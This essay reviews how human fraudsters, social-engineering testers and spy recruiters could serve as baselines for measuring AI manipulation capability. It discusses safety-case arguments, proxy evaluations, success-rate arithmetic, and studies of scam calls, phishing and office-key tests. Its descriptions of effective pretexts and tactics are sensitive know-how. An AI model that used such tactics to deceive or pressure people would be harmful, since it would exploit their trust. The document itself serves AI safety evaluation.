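# Con artists, social engineers and spy recruiters as baselines for AI influence over individuals

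## Targeted influence and the use of human professionals as a yardstick

Targeted influence means getting a particular person, the target, to believe or do something. Parents and salespeople do it every day. Fewer people make a living from the hostile kind, talking someone into giving up a password, a fortune or a state secret. Much of the experimental research on persuasion, including research on how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems persuade, instead measures how far a message or conversation shifts the average opinion of a group.

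Results from persuasion experiments are hard to compare with those of fraud. An experiment may report that one conversation moved average agreement with a policy by several points on a 100-point scale. A fraudster may take one person's life savings and fail with thousands of others, which amounts to almost no average effect because nearly everyone ignored the message. The experiment also does not show that anybody would hand over anything, which is what the fraudster wants. AI developers still have to judge whether their models could do serious harm by influencing people, and that harm may require influencing only one person.

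### What an average hides

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a typical method in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The percentage-point shift is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

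Suppose a hundred people rate the statement "I would put my savings into this investment", and all of them start at 0. A persuader talks to each of them, and their average rises to 5, while a control group stays at 0. Every person could have moved from 0 to 5, or five people could have moved from 0 to 100 while the other ninety-five did not move at all. Both produce the same average shift of 5 points. But if people invest only once they reach 50, the persuader earns nothing in the first case, while five people lose their savings in the second.

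Researchers can tell these cases apart if they keep each participant's ratings, but not from the average alone. Some publish more than the average, such as Hackenburg and colleagues, who also count how many people began opposed to a stance and ended up supporting it.

Even the full distribution leaves out something a professional would want to know, which is who the five are. A seller of fake investments does not care. The seller's targets are interchangeable: when one resists, another will do. Someone who needs the password of one particular administrator faces a designated target, a person who cannot be swapped for an easier one because only that person has what is wanted. A method that works on one person in twenty could make the seller rich and would probably fail against the administrator. (This is also why a success rate means little until someone says what it counts.)

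In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen argues that influence depends on the individual, the length of contact and the setting, so the same message can have different effects. Her definition of influence covers feelings as well as beliefs and actions, which matters for any fraud that starts with a friendship.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

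Writers on influence use terms such as persuasion and manipulation in overlapping ways. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) takes influence as the broadest term and divides it into persuasion, coercion and exploitation. Exploitation means taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. Its two forms are rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

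Other philosophers use "persuasion" only for the rational form. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, for example, explains manipulation by relating it to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. The wider usage fits con artists better because they mix rational persuasion with deception. A caller who pretends to be from the bank may give good security advice for most of the call.

Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three rough families. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. Others see it as trickery, which plants a false belief, an exaggerated fear or undeserved guilt. A third group treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion. Each family has counterexamples. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and tricks nobody, yet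 many people would call the nagging manipulative. The pressure theory, meanwhile, doesn't account for quiet misdirection. The dispute matters in practice because a test built on one theory will miss tactics that belong to another. Counting false statements, for example, would miss a supposed friend who turns cold whenever the target hesitates.

Deception is narrower. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out and then criticises the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. This doesn't require a lie, since people can deceive by wearing a police uniform, staying silent, or making a true statement that implies something untrue. A pretext works in much this way, using a false identity and story to make a request seem normal, often with the support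 of props and true details. "Deceive" is also a success verb, so a caller whose story the target sees through has lied without deceiving anyone.

Coercion works by force or threats. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from volitional coercion, in which the coercer arranges matters so that the victim must act to avoid harm, as in the standard example, "Your money or your life." A threat proposes to make someone worse off and an offer proposes to make them better off, so cash for secrets would normally count as an offer. Kiener also describes, however, the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that an offer coerces when refusal would leave the person with an unacceptable outcome. Feinberg's example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. An intelligence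 officer who offered to pay for the same treatment in return for documents would raise the same disputed question of whether the offer was coercive.

El-Sayed and colleagues excluded coercion from the scope of their 2024 paper and considered AI coercion largely hypothetical. That is understandable for physical force, but blackmail requires only information and words, so a comparison with human professionals has to include coercion.

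### Changing a mind and getting an act

Compliance means doing what someone asked, and it doesn't require a change of opinion. An employee who reads a password to a caller posing as a technician has acquired one false belief, about who is calling. Her views on password security may not have changed, in which case a survey about them would find no effect. Opinions can also change without compliance, as with the many people who come to agree that a charity deserves their money but never give any.

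Compliance alone also doesn't show why a person complied. Kiener mentions a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake but hands over the money out of pity. Most theorists would say that the robber did not coerce this victim, even though the robber got the money.

Some recent experiments measure belief and action separately. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had participants rate a belief from 0 to 100, talk to a model pursuing a hidden goal, and rate the belief again. They then asked participants to commit in principle to an action and to commit money. The study also distinguishes a model's propensity to manipulate (how often it uses manipulative tactics) from its efficacy (whether people change). Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a separate experiment on real charity donations.

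Such requests are still far less harmful than a fraudster's. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot defensibly cause participants real harm, so they limited their experiment to low-level harm.

### Why developers need to know what skilled influence looks like

A developer who wants to release a model has to give some reason to think it is safe. One of the simplest is an inability argument, which is that the model could not do a particular harm even with every safeguard removed. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, contrast this with a control argument, that the safeguards would stop the harm, and a trustworthiness argument, that the model could do the harm but would not.

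Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains an inability argument almost word for word. Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels poses an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. Harmful manipulation is one of the listed risks, although Google DeepMind (2026) calls that capability level exploratory. When Google added the category, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted a definition covering models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, and according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI makes it one of four risks that providers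 must always assess.

Developers cannot test a model on real victims to show that it is incapable of harming them. They therefore use a proxy evaluation, which tests the model on an easier or safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how this works. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways to cause unacceptable harm with the model. It then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those plans. The developer trains the model to do the tasks as well as it can. If the model still fails, the developer can argue that it could not carry out the plans. The argument also requires the red team to be about as good as real attackers at thinking up plans.

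Human professionals are relevant to that last condition. A red team that knows only short persuasive chats will use them as its proxy tasks. If the real danger is a three-month friendship, a model could fail every test and the results would still be weak evidence about the danger.

Professionals' performance also helps set the pass mark. Goemans and colleagues work through a hacking example about whether a model could raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To find out, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score on the same tasks without the model's help. The paper names spear phishing, a deceptive message written for one named recipient, as another route to harm. There too, a score means little unless evaluators know how well a competent human would have done.

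An attacker can do harm by deceiving one person, without moving public opinion. Gausen describes influence over a human as a weak link in other AI dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). In a report co-sponsored by the US Secret Service, Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab (2023) studied how attackers might aim tailored influence at high-value individuals or people close to them.

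*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on inability arguments and later ones to need other arguments, once models cross dangerous thresholds. Comparing models with human professionals would help show when they have crossed them.

### Three professions

Social engineering means getting information, access or money by deceiving people rather than by breaking into computers. Authorised social engineers do this to an organisation's staff, with the organisation's permission, to find out who would let an attacker in. They work by email, by telephone (voice phishing) or in person. They agree on limits with the client beforehand and report what happened.

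Fraudsters want money, and most can take it from anyone who will pay. Some need only one call, while others run romance-baiting scams, building affection or friendship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment.

Intelligence recruiters persuade people with access to secrets to pass them on. Their targets are often specific people, since few can open a given safe or attend a given meeting. The target may also risk prison or worse by agreeing, and experimenters could ask participants to do almost nothing that dangerous.

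### What makes a human baseline usable

Evaluators judge a model's result against a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the task. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) complain in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that well-known comparisons between humans and machines omit how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied. In one image-classification study, the "human performance" that the machine exceeded came from a single person.

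A claim that an AI system persuades better than humans should describe the humans it was compared with. Hackenburg and colleagues tested their AI systems against several kinds of human persuader, ranging from 132 ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters. The workers earned £12 an hour and had no time to prepare. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and a chance at a £1,000 prize. "Better than humans" would mean something quite different for each of these groups, neither of which included con artists.

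The task also needs to be defined carefully. "Persuading people" is too vague to compare, but two testers could both attempt "getting an employee to reveal a password in one phone call" and count successes in the same way. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to give people and machines the same trials, or at least closely matched ones.

Incentives are harder to match. Goemans and colleagues warn that study participants may be less determined than real attackers. A £1,000 prize is generous for an experiment but a poor substitute for a fraudster's income, and participants don't risk arrest.

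The comparison also depends on the conditions on each side. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Manipulation tests could use the same list unchanged. These details matter because, as *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* points out, the way a researcher administers a task can hide a real ability. For example, a telephone fraudster who has to type may score badly only because he can't use his voice. The list should also include the target's situation, since a volunteer in a study has been told to expect a conversation, unlike an employee at her desk.

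Few sources on human professionals are likely to meet all of these requirements at once. Experiments can define the group and match the conditions, but their stakes have to be artificial. Real frauds and recruitments have real stakes, but usually nobody recorded the failed attempts. Authorised tests fall between the two, because the targets are unsuspecting and the number of attempts is known, but the tester is safe whatever the outcome.

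## What a success rate counts

One campaign can have several correct success rates, even when someone has recorded every attempt. A success rate is the number of successes divided by a stated number of people or attempts, and both can be defined in more than one way. In a telephone fraud, the denominator could be everyone on the list, everyone who picked up, or everyone still listening after a minute. A success could be a polite conversation, the disclosure of a date of birth, or a bank transfer.

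### From a list of names to a result

To succeed with one person, an attacker first has to reach her. She then has to engage, instead of hanging up or deleting the message. After that she has to comply with the request and carry the act through. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = P(reached) × P(engages, once reached) × P(complies, once engaged) × P(carries it through, once she complies)

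Each factor counts only the people who passed the step before, so the multiplication is exact even if the steps depend on one another.

The last step is easy to forget. A customer may agree on the telephone to move her savings, then change her mind after mentioning it to her daughter on the way to the bank. Even a completed theft may not pay. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, notes that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password needs an accomplice, often an unwitting one, to receive the money and send it on in a way that can't be reversed. Herley thinks the supply of accomplices limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords.

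### A fake agency and 644 older adults

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) simulated such a scam by inventing a US agency and contacting 644 people in the Chicago area about suspicious activity on their retirement benefits file. The participants, whose average age was 85.6, already belonged to a long-running study of ageing but did not know about this experiment. In the last three months of 2021, the researchers posted two letters to each person, emailed the 223 who had an email address on file, and had a live agent try every telephone number twice.

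The agent spoke to 203 people, of whom 186 answered a call and 17 rang the number given in the letters and emails. Ninety-seven of the 203 were sceptical (they refused to cooperate, for example, or asked what the agency was) and gave no personal information. The researchers classed the other 106 as "conversion". This category included people who merely showed no scepticism, as well as people who confirmed that they had not changed their account details or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, which a fraudster can use for identity theft. About 12% of the 644 gave personal information and close to 5% gave the four digits, so more than a quarter of the "conversions" gave none.

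| What counts as success | People | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking to the agent | 203 | 644 on the list | 31.5% |
| "Conversion" | 106 | 644 on the list | 16.4% |
| "Conversion" | 106 | 203 reached | 52% |
| Giving personal information | about 77 | 644 on the list | 12% |
| Giving personal information | about 77 | 203 reached | 38% |
| Giving the four digits | about 30 | 644 on the list | close to 5% |
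| Giving the four digits | about 30 | 203 reached | about 15% |

If "engages" means talking without scepticism, the success rate for obtaining personal information is 0.315 × 0.52 × 0.73, or about 12%. The fourth factor, the share of people who lose money after giving information, is missing because the researchers stole nothing. If that share were one in four, the final rate would be 3%.

The chain also shows how much of the result has little to do with persuasion. If the agent had convinced everyone who came to the phone to drop their guard, and the other factors had stayed the same, 23% of the list would have given personal information. Reaching everybody, with no improvement in persuasion, would have raised the figure to 38%. This second estimate assumes that the people who never answered were like those who did, and they probably weren't. The unreached group scored better on a test of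 scam awareness than the "conversion" group and about as well as the sceptics, although dementia was more common in the unreached group than among the sceptics.

Press reports cited different rows of the table. ABA Banking Journal reported that more than 30% of the participants engaged with the scam in some manner, which is true but includes the 97 who saw reason to doubt it. The Washington Times (2023) gave the 16.4% and then wrote that nearly three-quarters of "the group" provided personal information. "The group" means the 106, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean the 644.

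Twelve of the 17 people who rang the agency themselves "converted" (71%), against 94 of the 186 who answered a call (51%). Yu and colleagues conclude that those who call in are more vulnerable. That is plausible, since they had read a letter or email and decided to act on it, but the sample is so small that if three of the 12 had grown suspicious, the rate would have been 53%, about the same as for the others. Those 12 are also under 2% of the 644 people who were sent the letter, so a fraudster who relied on post alone could report the same result as a success rate of 71% or 2%.

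Yu and colleagues think real fraudsters would do better than their agent. Fraudsters impersonate real agencies and pressure people, whereas this agent used an invented name and no high-pressure tactics. The participants were also highly educated, averaging 16 years of schooling. But most lived in retirement communities or other housing for older people, and 13% had dementia, so the rates may not apply to younger people with jobs.

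An experiment on working people produced much lower rates. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues rang 3,000 work telephones at Arizona State University with recorded messages modelled on real scams. Of the recipients, 8.5% pressed a key to continue, and 4.9% entered at least one digit when the recording asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. Only 1.2% then said, in a short survey at the end of the call, that the scam had convinced them. Most calls went to voicemail, so the 8.5% depends on how many people answered as well as how many of those continued.

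Even the 4.9% is uncertain. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not record which digits people pressed, and a few recipients said they had entered a false number. Tu and colleagues therefore subtracted those who said they hadn't believed the call, which left 3.7% as "possibly tricked". That figure is an average across ten versions of the call, each sent to 300 people. The least successful version, about an unclaimed tax return, possibly tricked one person (0.3%). The most successful, about withheld pay, displayed a payroll office as the caller and possibly tricked 31 (10.3%).

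### At least one success in n tries

Attackers usually get more than one try. If every try has the same chance p of success, and no try affects another, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the 16.4% "conversion" rate, the chance of at least one success among ten people is about 83%. At the 5% rate for the four digits, it is about 40%. At the 52% rate, it is over 99.9%, but that figure applies only to ten people whom the attacker already has on the phone. The formula amplifies any vagueness about the denominator.

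The assumption that attempts are independent often fails in a workplace, because colleagues talk. In Tu and colleagues' study, the university's journalism school noticed the scam less than three hours after the first calls, and about four and a half hours in it emailed a warning to all its staff and faculty. The warning made no visible difference to the overall results because the school had under 2% of the telephones in the sample, but in an office of ten people, one such email would reach everybody. Volume alone also attracts attention. At about the same time as the warning, the university's telephone office began blocking some of the calls because they were clogging the lines, and Herley notes that mass attacks generally alert defenders.

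A made-up example shows how much warnings can matter. Suppose an attacker tries ten colleagues one after another, with a 16.4% chance of success each time. If nobody raises the alarm, the attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose anyone who resists has a 30% chance of raising the alarm, which ends the attack. Each try then has a 0.836 × 0.7 = 0.585 chance of failing without an alarm, leaving the attacker free to try the next person. The overall chance of success falls to 39%, and trying more colleagues could never raise it above 40%. If resisters raise the alarm only 10% of the time, the chance of success over ten tries is 62%.

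Attempts can also fail together even if the targets never talk to each other. If a pretext mentions a department that the company doesn't have, all ten employees have the same reason to refuse. Suppose half of pretexts work on 32.8% of people and the other half work on nobody. The average success rate is still 16.4%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts with the same pretext falls to 49%.

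Repeated tries on the same person may not be independent. In the Chicago experiment, 125 of the 644 people (19.4%) answered the first call. If everyone had had an independent 19.4% chance of answering the second call, 35% would have answered at least once. Only 29% did, presumably because some people never answer calls from unfamiliar numbers. Compliance may depend on the person in the same way. In the extreme case, 16.4% of people would always fall for a given story and the rest never would, so ten calls to one person would be no more likely to succeed than a single call.

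Past success can also make the next attempt easier. DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues write in *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (2024) that repeat and chronic victims account for much of what scams cost older adults. A fraudster with a list of people who have already paid can expect a higher success rate than one who calls people at random.

### When the next person will not do

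In the formula, n is the number of interchangeable targets, so trying more people helps only an attacker who would accept any of them. A fraudster whose story works on one person in a thousand can try it on 100,000 people and expect about a hundred victims. If the attacker needs to deceive one particular person, the chance of success is still one in a thousand.

Some cases fall in between. An intruder who needs any one employee's login at a firm of forty has interchangeable targets, but only forty of them, and they may warn each other.

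An attacker who tailors a message to one person may still be free to choose someone else, so a tailored message doesn't imply a designated target. Herley separates scalable attacks, whose cost barely rises as the number of targets grows, from non-scalable ones, which need work on each target. Spear phishing that draws on research into the recipient is non-scalable, but Herley expects it may succeed much more often than a mass mailing. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attacker who works this way reaches far fewer people and so has to pick people worth more than average. That is possible only if wealth is visible and concentrated in few hands. This attacker still chooses the targets, though, and can move on to another wealthy person if one refuses.

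Attackers who want money tend to favor interchangeable targets. Herley's condition for a profitable attack is that the average gain across all attempts, including failures, exceeds the cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. Exploiting this may work occasionally, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains that fraudsters do better by separating likely payers from everyone else.

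An intelligence officer who needs one official's documents can't reject that official as too difficult and try someone else. The officer can only raise the chance of success with her, for example by learning more about her or by waiting until her circumstances change. A service that badly wants the documents may also be willing to spend more than any fraudster could recover.

### Missing failures and missing victims

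Outside experiments, the number of attempts is often unknown, because fraudsters don't publish their failures and few people report a call they ignored. According to *Statement of Christine Kieffer* (2026), Americans sent the Federal Trade Commission 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. A success rate can't be calculated from these figures without a count of attempts.

Many victims go uncounted too. Yu and colleagues point out that older people may not realise they were defrauded, may have forgotten it, or may keep quiet out of shame or fear of losing their independence. In their data, 12.6% of the sceptical group said they had been victims of fraud in the past, against 6.7% of the "conversion" group. The difference could easily be chance, but it would make sense if the people who fall for scams most readily are also the least likely to recognise them afterwards.

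Estimates of unreported losses vary widely. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, or four to 34 times as much, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by 7.1 to estimate that Americans of all ages lost $148.2 billion in 2025.

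Some of the people who publish figures have a reason to prefer high ones. Social-Engineer LLC, a firm that companies hire to test their staff, called more than 20,000 of its clients' employees under false identities. AARP's *Research Shows When Phone Scammers Are Most Likely to Succeed* reports that 53% handed over information such as a password, but this counts only the 5,690 calls that the firm completed. The rate among everyone it called is about 15% at most. Both numbers are legitimate, but a firm that sells protection against such calls will naturally prefer the larger one. Organisations that campaign against fraud have a similar but weaker incentive. Kieffer, who co-wrote the Chicago study and heads the foundation that helped run it, told a US Senate committee that its 16% figure, extrapolated nationally, suggests that millions of older Americans are vulnerable. She did mention that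 the 16% includes people who merely showed no scepticism.

Con artists' memoirs are the worst source. In *Catch Me If You Can* (1980), Frank Abagnale described passing $2.5 million in bad cheques as a teenager while posing as an airline pilot, a doctor and a lawyer. Newspaper reporters had already discredited the story in 1978, as WHYY's *Could this famous conman be lying about his story?* recounts. A spokesman for Pan Am, the airline Abagnale said he had defrauded of the $2.5 million, told one of them that "it never happened". The author Alan Logan later found from public records that Abagnale had spent most of those years in prison.

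Abagnale told the reporters that their sources were too embarrassed to admit he had conned them, an explanation that would fit any denial. He told WHYY that Logan's book, which he had not read, was not worth a comment. But he has conceded, in a statement on his blog quoted by LADbible, that his co-writer "over dramatised and exaggerated some of the story".

The fraud Logan found in the records was much smaller. In 1969 Abagnale, dressed as a pilot for another airline, followed a flight attendant named Paula Parks up and down the East Coast. She never trusted him, but her parents did and took him into their home in Baton Rouge, where he stole about $1,200 from them using their cheques.

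## Social engineering tests on employees

Companies that hire someone to try to deceive their staff learn about the attempts that fail as well as those that succeed. Researchers have used the same method in controlled experiments.

### How a test runs

Before a test begins, the client gives permission and sets limits. Kirk, Foreman and colleagues (2019) describe a small test in *Sit Back, Relax, And Tell Me All Your Secrets*. An insurance company wanted to know whether its training stopped employees from giving away sensitive information, so it asked a cybersecurity centre at Middle Georgia State University to supply a team of student attackers. The agreement let three students try to deceive employees in person, by telephone and online. The students could not share sensitive information with anyone outside the company, and they had to keep the results private for two years.

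The students then researched the company. They found accident reports, credit card statements and requests for sponsorship cheques in its rubbish, and used these documents to build pretexts. They also rehearsed, with one person playing the caller and another the victim.

In one call, a student asked about a sponsorship payment, claiming it had not arrived. The employee checked and said the cheque was in the post. The student then asked for the money to be paid into a different account, and the employee refused. The students had agreed to end any call in which an employee rejected two attempts to prove the caller's identity, because continuing might have alerted the staff.

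A test ends with a report to the client. Kirk and colleagues thought the most significant result of the cheque call was that the student had gained the employee's trust, though a thief would have considered the call a failure. A client looking for weaknesses may reasonably care about both the trust gained and the call's failure.

Kirk and colleagues warn that employees may see social engineering tests as a breach of trust and start to regard their managers as adversaries.

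### Office keys and a telephone call

A single test has no control group, so it can't show whether training works. *Experimental social engineering*, Bullée's 2017 doctoral thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, compared employees who had been warned about social engineering with employees who had not. In one experiment, strangers visited employees in their offices and asked for their office keys. In another, a caller asked employees to download and run software from an untrustworthy website (the software was harmless).

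| Request | Employees tested | Expected to comply, in a survey | Complied, no warning | Complied, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an office key to a stranger | 162 | 3% | 59% | 37% |
| Install software after a call | 92 | 0% | 40% | 17% |

Some employees gave the visitors more than they had asked for. According to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), employees often handed over a whole bunch of keys, including those to their own home and car.

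The survey figures come from Bullée's summary for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, which describes the respondents as academic researchers in the Netherlands. None of the respondents expected to install the software, but 40% of the unwarned employees did. People are evidently poor at predicting how they would react to such a call, which is a problem for any study that asks them to. For example, *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques Across Different Types of Social Engineering* (2026) gives success rates of 6.6% for voice phishing and 48.3% for phishing emails, but its participants answered yes or no to test examples. The low figure for calls may only mean that people expect to be suspicious on the telephone.

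Claiming authority didn't help the visitors much. *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues) reports on 31 "offenders" who visited 118 employees, half of them using authority to get the key. The thesis, with its larger sample, found that authority had no effect on compliance. In the 2026 study, authority was the least successful appeal in phishing emails, well behind greed. Both results go against a common view of how con artists work, though a student claiming authority may be less convincing than a practised impostor.

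In the email experiment, Bullée sent 593 employees a message asking for personal details, and a randomly chosen half of the messages opened with a personalised phrase. Of the employees who received the generic message, 19.3% complied, compared with 28.9% of those who received the personalised one. The thesis calls the personalised version spear phishing, but it is a very mild form because only the opening differed. A real attacker might write the whole message around the recipient's job. Employees with less than four years' service were more likely to comply, perhaps because they knew less about what the university would normally ask of them.

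### How long a warning lasts

Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, tested 48 researchers in one building. Four bachelor's students phoned them on an ordinary Monday, all using the same script. Some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder either one or two weeks before the calls.

In the unwarned group, 12 of the 26 people (46%) installed the software. Only one of the 11 people warned a week earlier (9%) installed it, but six of the 11 warned two weeks earlier (55%) did. Bullée and colleagues conclude that a warning protects people only in the short term.

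The groups are too small to say how fast the protection fades. By an exact test, which suits small samples, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the unwarned and one-week groups about 6% of the time. The figure is about the same for the gap between the one-week and two-week groups, so both results narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. But Bullée's summary for CREST reports that the benefit also disappeared with time in the office-key experiment, which makes some fading more likely.

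The 9% probably also makes the leaflet look more effective than it was. Bullée and colleagues counted anyone who couldn't remember receiving it as unwarned, so the figure covers only people who remembered the leaflet, and they may have been more careful to begin with. A company that emails a leaflet to everybody should expect a smaller effect.

The Twente results are useful human baselines because the targets were unsuspecting, the groups were clearly defined and the request was one that a criminal might make. But the callers in the 48-person study were students aged 21 to 24 reading from a script, and the study counted only people who answered the telephone. A model that persuaded 40% of such people to install software would match a student with a script, but we would still know little about how it compares with a professional.

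### The story and the voice

Tu and colleagues' 2019 scam calls to university staff played recordings, so the researchers could change one feature of a call and keep the rest the same. "Possibly tricked" again means that someone entered digits and did not later say the call had failed to convince them.

| What the researchers changed | Possibly tricked |
|---|---|
| Story: tax office, or the university's own payroll | 3 of 600, or 39 of 600 |
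| Number displayed: Washington, or toll-free | 2 of 300, or 12 of 300 |
| Synthetic voice: male, or female | 2 of 300, or 10 of 300 |
| Male voice: synthetic, or human | 2 of 300, or 6 of 300 |
| Accent: Indian, or American | 3 of 300, or 6 of 300 |
| Caller's name: absent, or a payroll office | 21 of 300, or 31 of 300 |
| Motive: reward, or fear | 19 of 600, or 23 of 600 |

The caller's story made by far the clearest difference. The 39 people counted under it are the 21 who responded to a call about withheld pay and the 18 who responded to one about a bonus. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Tu and colleagues found only one other statistically significant effect, that of the toll-free number, which they describe as somewhat minor. The paper's abstract still identifies a spoofed caller ID as the key factor. The version that displayed a payroll office's name tricked the most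 people, but its lead over the same call without the name could easily be due to chance.

The comparison between stories is flawed because the payroll calls displayed a local number and the tax calls displayed a Washington one. But another version of the tax call also displayed a local number, and it possibly tricked six people, compared with 21 for the payroll call without a name. The story therefore accounts for most of the gap.

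The voice may still matter. The researchers tested different voices only on the tax story, which hardly anyone believed, and with so few victims even a threefold difference could be luck. A recording also can't react to doubt or answer a question, so the study didn't test skill in conversation. But no change of voice or phone number made the tax story as effective as the payroll story. The most successful tax call possibly tricked 4% of recipients, and the least successful payroll call 6%.

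People's explanations are consistent with this. Most of those who rejected the tax calls and gave a reason said that the tax office wouldn't ring them like this, or that they already knew about such scams. People convinced by the payroll calls mostly mentioned something in the story, such as wanting to be paid. The university's human resources department wouldn't let the researchers use its name, so these calls used the name of an invented office, the "W-2 Administration" (after a US tax form), which only had to sound like part of the university.

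A caller the target knows may do even better. Tu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which female colleagues phoned 50 employees who already knew them, and 32% gave out their online banking usernames and passwords. This resembles betrayal by an insider more than impersonation, but it gives some idea of what an impostor gains by passing for a colleague.

### A contest at DEF CON

In a 2010 contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, contestants phoned real companies. *Social Engineering Capture the Flag Results* (Hadnagy, Aharoni and O'Gorman, 2010) reports on the contest for Social-Engineer.org, the group that ran it. The group wanted to raise awareness of the danger of social engineering, including by unskilled callers, so it had a reason to emphasise successes.

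Each contestant received the name of a company and had two weeks to research it without contacting it. At the conference, the contestant had 25 minutes to telephone the company's employees and collect as many items as possible from a list of 25. After the contest caused alarm in the industry, only 15 of the 33 scheduled contestants took part. They made 135 calls to 15 companies and obtained at least one item from 14 of the companies.

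Most of the items were harmless, such as which web browser the company used, who supplied the cafeteria's food and how the company disposed of its rubbish. Many of the answers were publicly available. The rules barred contestants from seeking passwords, credit card numbers or Social Security numbers, and from calling government agencies, schools or banks. The most serious item was getting an employee to open a web address supplied by the caller, which a criminal could use to attack the computer. Contestants managed this at 87% of the companies.

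Only 11 employees resisted at all, even on a generous definition, and often out of impatience rather than suspicion. The 135 calls include some that reached nobody useful, so the other 124 can't all be counted as successes. Hadnagy and colleagues don't report how many employees the contestants spoke to, so the contest has a success rate for companies but not for individuals.

When an employee resisted, the contestant called someone else at the same company, and this worked every time. At one company several employees in a row resisted, but after three calls the next person answered the questions. The only company that gave away nothing was one where everyone the contestant could reach was too busy to talk.

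Most contestants had planned to approach a chosen employee or group with a story designed for them. Often that person didn't answer, and the contestant had to move on because they had only 25 minutes. Most of the successful calls went to call centres, where someone always picks up and the job is to be helpful. Many callers were inexperienced, and some froze and ended the call when an employee asked for a staff number. Professionals with more time to prepare would probably have got past such questions, but they would also have been after more valuable information than the contestants, who were asking for details such as the name of a caterer.

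### What testing firms report

Far larger samples are available, but they all come from companies that sell security tests and training. Fortra's latest benchmark covers 14 million recipients of simulated phishing emails. According to THE Journal's *Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026), 5.42% clicked on a link and 1.99% submitted a password. Schick (2018) reports a much higher rate, with 27% of the employees tested by the security firm Positive Technologies clicking on a phishing link or falling for another technique.

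Employees didn't necessarily become five times more careful in the meantime. Positive Technologies tested several of its own clients and counted more than one kind of failure. A tester can make an email as easy or as hard to spot as the client wants. Without a standard level of difficulty, we can't use these rates to tell whether one workforce is more gullible than another, or whether a model writes better emails than a person.

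Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* found that 10.5% of recipients reported the simulated phishing email. In a company of 1,000 people with average results, 20 would give away a password and 105 would report the email. Fortra considers 10.5% too low, but says that even one employee's report can decide whether a campaign succeeds. The outcome depends on whether the security team reads that report before the attacker uses one of the 20 passwords.

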